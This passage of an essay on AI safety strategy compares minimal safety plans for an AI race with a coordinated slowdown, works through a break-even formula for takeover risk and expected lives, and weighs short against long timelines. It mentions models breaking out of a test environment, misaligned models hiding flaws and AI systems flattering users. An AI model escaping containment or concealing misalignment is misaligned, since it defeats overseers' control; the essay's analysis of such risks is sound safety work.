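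Semafor had the opposite worry, that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. It also reported that supporters of faster AI development had already criticised the plan. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the scenario, gave a more practical reason, citing Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and that those who have a plausible plan ready shape the future.

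Such a crisis may have begun within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D's from 30% to 20%, according to Lawfare. He was also encouraged by the employees' statement on pacing AI development. These are one forecaster's opinions, and he was responding to events, not to the effect of any plan. Most of the probability he took from Plan D did not go to Plan A.

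The pairing shows that researchers can plan for a race and argue against it without contradicting themselves. A reader who finds the roadmap on the project's site also finds a better plan beside it and a warning that the roadmap may well fail. But good intentions and clear labels don't determine a document's effect. Ngo's complaint applies to the scenario even though the scenario is meant to stop the race, and a company can still copy the roadmap's advice and ignore the rest.

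### What to write into a minimal plan

A planner can reduce these dangers by stating four things prominently: the assumptions, the remaining risk, the alternative the planner would prefer, and the events that would make the plan obsolete. They belong in the opening paragraph and in any summary or set of slides, because most busy readers won't get as far as an appendix. With invented dates and probabilities, the opening might read:

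> This plan assumes that the developer using it will accept no more than three months' delay. We think there is a 60% chance that no leading developer will accept a longer one. Even if one of them carries out all our measures, we estimate a 10 to 20% risk of AI takeover, which is unacceptable. We would much prefer a verified agreement to slow down, and anyone who can help bring one about should do that first. We will review the plan every March and September, and withdraw it if developers gain six months or more for safety work.

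Giving the assumption a 60% probability avoids presenting it as certain. Readers can dispute that figure, and the planner can revise it. "If developers race" is safer wording than "since developers will race", and a planner who does mean to predict a race should say who could still prevent it.

The planner should state the remaining risk as a number or a range, even a rough one, and say whether it is acceptable. An executive can't learn from "substantially reduces the risk" how much risk is left. The planner should also say what the estimate depends on, so that a company that adopts half the measures can't quote the figure for all of them.

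A plan that names an alternative also needs to give someone a reason to pursue it. Hobbhahn could add Akash's briefings and emergency preparations to his list, even if he left the details to people who know governments better. Technical planners can also favour measures that are useful both in a race and under the alternative. For example, tools that let a company check what its own chips are doing might later help an inspector check them.

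A withdrawal has to be as public as the original plan, since old copies will keep circulating. The planner should put a notice on the first page, explain which assumption failed, and link to a plan that uses the extra time. The planner should also review the plan if a company or government cites it as a reason to reject a slowdown. In that case, the planner should publicly object, and rewrite or withdraw the plan if the objection doesn't work.

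## Estimating the lives saved and the break-even point

To check whether a minimal plan's direct benefit outweighs any damage it does to the chance of a coordinated slowdown, a planner can express both as changes in the overall risk of AI takeover. The algebra is short, but the numbers are much harder to estimate because nobody has measured any of them.

### The formula

Suppose that either there is a coordinated slowdown, with probability *h*, or the race continues. Let *S* be the risk of takeover under a slowdown and *R* the risk in a race without the plan. The overall risk is then *hS* + (1 − *h*)*R*.

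Adoption, *a*, is the probability that a developer carries out the plan and would not have done so without it. If that happens, the risk in a race falls by *d*, so on average the plan lowers the risk in a race to *R*′ = *R* − *ad*. This reduction applies only if the race continues, so the plan's direct gain is (1 − *h*)*ad*.

Now suppose the plan also lowers the chance of a slowdown by *e*, for instance by making the race look inevitable. The world then races at risk *R*′ in cases where it would have slowed down at risk *S*, which costs *e*(*R*′ − *S*). Subtracting this from the direct gain leaves:

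net gain = (1 − *h*)*ad* − *e*(*R*′ − *S*)

The break-even loss is the value of *e* at which the net gain is zero:

break-even loss = (1 − *h*)*ad* / (*R*′ − *S*)

For example, let *h* be 10%, *S* 7%, *R* 50% and *d* ten percentage points. With 50% adoption, the plan lowers the risk in a race to 45%. The direct gain is 90% of five points, or 4.5 points, and the break-even loss is 4.5 / 38, or about 11.8 points. The chance of a slowdown is only 10%, so the plan can't do net harm by making one less likely. Even if it made a slowdown impossible, the overall risk would fall from 45.7% to 45%.

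That margin is thin, because a plan is safe from this kind of harm only if *h* is below *ad* / (*R* − *S*), which is 11.6% here. Someone who gives a slowdown a 20% chance can't rely on the guarantee. The plan could also do harm in ways the formula leaves out, such as speeding up the race, and *d* is negative if the measures backfire.

With 5% adoption and the other figures unchanged, the direct gain is 0.45 points, and the plan breaks even if it lowers the chance of a slowdown by about 1.1 points. It would do net harm if it lowered that chance from 10% to 8.8%. For many plans the lower adoption figure is probably more accurate, since companies resist measures that burden their staff and already do some of the sensible ones. If a plan makes a slowdown more likely, *e* is negative and the plan's benefit grows. Raising *h* by one point would nearly double the net gain at 5% adoption.

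### From risk to lives

If a takeover kills all 8 billion people, the direct gain is 360 million expected lives at 50% adoption and 36 million at 5%.

A takeover might kill fewer people, since an AI that cared about humans even slightly might take nearly everything else and leave them the solar system. At least one researcher who discusses this possibility would still call it an existential catastrophe. If a takeover killed a quarter of humanity on average, the gains would be 90 million and 9 million lives. The break-even loss would stay the same, because the benefit and the harm would both shrink by three quarters. It would change only if takeovers were more or less deadly in a race than under a slowdown.

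If we also count 100 billion future people who will live only if there is no takeover, the direct gains rise to about 4.9 billion and 490 million lives, and the break-even loss again stays the same. Counting future people also makes an AI that spares the living but prevents later generations almost as bad as one that kills everyone.

For people who count only present lives, a slowdown also has a drawback, because faster AI might prevent some deaths sooner. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay like the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario could lose at most 600 million lives, and only if faster AI would have ended death at once. In the first example, a slowdown prevents about 3 billion expected deaths, so even this extreme assumption would reduce its value by only a fifth and raise the break-even loss from 11.8 to 14.8 points. Far fewer lives would be lost in the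 scenario Astral Codex Ten imagines, because the strong but limited AI permitted under Plan A might cure cancer by 2035.

A large number of expected lives saved doesn't help much in choosing between plans. If one researcher's document has a 1 in 100,000 chance of adoption, its direct gain is 7,200 expected lives, but raising the chance of a slowdown by 1 in 100,000 saves about 34,000. If the document also lowered the chance of a slowdown by about 2 in a million, that would cancel its benefit. Nobody can detect an effect that small, so for a very obscure plan the calculation can't establish whether the net effect is good or bad.

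### What else the effort could buy

If a planner spent the same effort on a slowdown and raised the chance of one by *g*, the overall risk would fall by *g*(*R* − *S*). With the illustrative figures, that reduction equals the plan's direct gain if *g* is about 10.5 percentage points at 50% adoption, or 1.05 points at 5%.

Raising *h* by one point reduces the overall risk by 0.43 points, and raising adoption by one point reduces it by 0.09. So a planner should prefer the minimal plan only if they could raise adoption by about five points as easily as they could raise the chance of a slowdown by one. An engineer with friends on a company's safety team might well manage that, but a former diplomat probably couldn't.

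The opportunity cost is in addition to any harm to the slowdown. Suppose a plan with 5% adoption lowers *h* by 0.5 points. Its net gain is about 0.24 points, so it passes the break-even test. But if the same people could have raised *h* by 0.6 points instead, they would have reduced the risk by 0.26 points, so the plan would be a slightly worse use of their time.

The calculation treats a slowdown as all or nothing, which may undervalue work towards one. In a comment collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt called Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, because even a partial or poorly executed version would help. He thought verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. Work on these could lower the risk in a race even if no government signed an agreement. Minimal plans can also make a slowdown safer, but when *h* is 10%,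 reducing *S* by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by only 0.1 points.

### Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's figures

The 7% in the examples is Greenblatt's estimate for strong international cooperation. His estimate for almost no safety effort is 75%, which can replace the 50% used for *R*.

Shlegeris's 10 to 20% already includes the effect of his plan, so it corresponds to *R* − *d*. Taking the midpoint and keeping *d* at ten points gives an *R* of 25%. His 1% was a target for the overall risk and is used here as *S*. All three sets of figures in the table keep *h* at 10%.

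| Figures | Adoption | Direct gain (points) | Break-even loss (points) | Rise in *h* that would do as much good (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: *S* 7%, *R* 50% | 50% | 4.5 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| | 5% | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Greenblatt: *S* 7%, *R* 75% | 50% | 4.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| | 5% | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Shlegeris: *S* 1%, *R* 25% | 50% | 4.5 | 23.7 | 18.8 |
| | 5% | 0.45 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

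With Greenblatt's figures, even a widely adopted plan could do net harm if it reduced the chance of a slowdown by more than about seven tenths. But 50% adoption is hard to imagine in a world where companies make almost no effort, so the 5% row fits his 75% figure better. Across Shlegeris's range, the break-even loss is about 19 to 32 points at 50% adoption and 1.6 to 2.4 points at 5%.

In the table, pessimists should tolerate far less damage to a slowdown than optimists should, but much of that difference comes from holding *d* at ten points, which is 40% of a 25% risk but only 13% of a 75% risk. If the plan instead removes a fifth of whatever risk a race carries, the break-even loss for all three sets of figures is between 10 and 12 points at 50% adoption and about one point at 5% adoption. People who disagree badly about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on how much damage to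 a slowdown they should tolerate, as long as they agree on what share of the danger the plan removes.

### The dispute over *d*

That share is disputed. In an online exchange, one researcher guessed that the risk of takeover might fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on huge amounts of fairly ordinary machine-learning research at the relevant time, which would make *d* 45 percentage points. A critic agreed that the size of the reduction was unclear but thought it couldn't be that large, because the measures would tend to work or fail together. Mistakes in carrying out the control measures would add risk.

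An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 50% chance of stopping a takeover that would otherwise happen. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in eight, so they cut a 50% risk of takeover to about 6%. Suppose instead that in 40% of cases alignment is so hard that no safeguard works, and that in the rest each safeguard works five times in six. Each one still works half the time overall, but all three now fail about 40% of the time. The risk then falls only to about 20%, and *d* is about 30 percentage points instead of 44.

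*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends alternatives at every level, so that each part of a plan, and each of its subparts, has several ways to succeed. In the example, though, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely change the 20%, because most of the remaining risk comes from cases in which no safeguard of that kind works.

The two researchers also disagreed about who would do the work. The critic's side asked why nobody was requesting a billion dollars to start now if ordinary research was enough. The first researcher answered that the work is hard to check and scale up, so money alone wouldn't get it done, and that AI systems would probably be easier to direct than the machine-learning community. The critic replied that hard-to-check work is also hard to entrust to AI systems that flatter their users and produce plausible rubbish, and that supervising them might take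 so much effort that people would do better without their help. Both sides called their views guesses.

Kokotajlo's comments to 80,000 Hours imply a low *d* for any plan that allows only three months. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, because a clever misaligned model could hide the problem until it was too late to fix. Developers might also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of their training. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough with human researchers alone, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people.

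The 45-point guess is best read as an upper limit for a minimal plan, because it assumes a lot of work done very well, and a hurried developer will do less of it and do it worse. At 5% adoption, a *d* of 45 points would give a direct gain of about two points, or 160 million expected lives. At the same adoption rate, a *d* of one point would give 3.6 million expected lives. Adoption and *d* matter almost entirely through their product, so a powerful plan that hardly any developers use can be worth as much as a weak one that many use.

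### Which guesses matter most

All five inputs are guesses, but some affect the answer much more than others. The table below starts from the example with 5% adoption and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Break-even loss (points) | High value | Break-even loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown, *h* | 5% | 1.1 | 20% | 0.9 |
| Risk under a slowdown, *S* | 1% | 0.9 | 15% | 1.3 |
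| Risk in a race, *R* | 25% | 2.6 | 75% | 0.7 |
| Adoption, *a* | 1% | 0.2 | 50% | 11.8 |
| Reduction if adopted, *d* | 1 point | 0.1 | 45 points | 5.0 |

The range for *h* is the AI Futures Project's estimate of the chance of Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo said he had asked many people what would be politically possible and didn't think anyone knew. He thinks people in Washington understand what is feasible today but are bad at predicting what will be feasible once AI has changed things. Hobbhahn also thought at first that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. According to Mowshowitz, he then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, not that the plan was unrealistic. The uncertainty about *h* hardly affects the break-even loss, but it does determine whether the plan could do more harm than good by ruining a slowdown altogether.

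The upper value for *S*, 15%, is Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, including catastrophes other than takeover. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the first years, and the second most likely is that the deal breaks down. Astral Codex Ten adds that a country could build a dangerous AI with hidden chips, though the planners think this would take more than a decade. A longer slowdown also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

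Nate Soares of MIRI would presumably choose a higher figure. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the plan might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. A higher *S* makes a slowdown less valuable, which makes a minimal plan look better by comparison. However, anyone who shares Soares's reason should also lower *d*, since minimal plans depend on the same kind of research with far less time.

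The AI Futures Project has used about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems, to explore the difference between a race and a slowdown. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average, though a couple still ended badly. In one, the players limited computing power without making research transparent, so they learned little about alignment, and a new government then let development race ahead. The exercises can reveal ways a deal could fail, but they can't supply values for *R* or *S*, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned.

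Adoption strongly affects the answer and is the easiest input to investigate. A planner can ask the safety staff at three or four companies which measures they already use, which others they would use, and what would stop them. Candid answers might show that adoption is nearer 1% than 50%, which would change the result more than learning whether the race is 50% or 75% likely to end in takeover.

### Whether to concentrate on short timelines

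A minimal plan is most useful if timelines are short, while work on a slowdown often needs more time. Comparing them means weighting the benefits under short and long timelines by how likely each timeline is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's work on a minimal plan lowers the risk by 0.45 points if timelines are short, but by only 0.05 points if they are long and better methods replace it. A year's work on a slowdown lowers the risk by 0.2 points if timelines are short and 0.5 points if they are long. If there is time for only one, the minimal plan is better when the chance of short timelines is above 64%.

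But if timelines are long, the planner can do the urgent work first and the slower work afterward, which is a good argument for starting with the urgent work. The argument fails when the slower work has to happen in a fixed order. If starting a year late would cut the benefit of the slowdown work from 0.5 to 0.3 points in the long case, the minimal plan should come first only when the chance of short timelines is above about 44%.

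There are other reasons to prioritise short timelines. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to join the field, so each person's work matters more. The AI systems will also resemble today's, so researchers can prepare for them with less guesswork. It is also easier to switch to slower projects if AI arrives later than expected than to speed them up if it arrives early. The case for prioritising longer timelines is that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later, and that a future US government may be more willing to regulate.

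Whether to work on short timelines also depends on how dangerous AI is. Somebody who thinks the overall risk is low may expect most of it to come from an unusually fast and unprepared transition, which is a reason to work on short timelines. But if they think the risk is very high, they may expect humanity to survive only if it gets many more years, and would do better to work on gaining that time.

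Planners can prepare for a scenario other than the one they consider most likely. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that safety plans vary so much in usefulness that the best one may help in only a minority of futures. Another participant complained that for years he had predicted AGI by 2026 to 2028 while others planned for the 2030s, and thought people neglected the near term because it was hard to plan for. Kokotajlo's median forecast is now that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

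Short timelines don't rule out a slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China could start one today by switching off their data centres and sending people to feel whether the chips were cold. This would be very expensive, because the chips couldn't serve customers until monitoring devices were ready, and he thought a crash programme to build those would take 6 to 18 months. A planner who sets *h* to zero for short timelines is therefore assuming that governments would reject such an expensive slowdown, even after a serious incident.

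People can also specialise. Someone already working at a frontier developer can do the most good in the next year or two, while a student will have little influence until later. The two should probably choose different projects even if they agree on when powerful AI will arrive.
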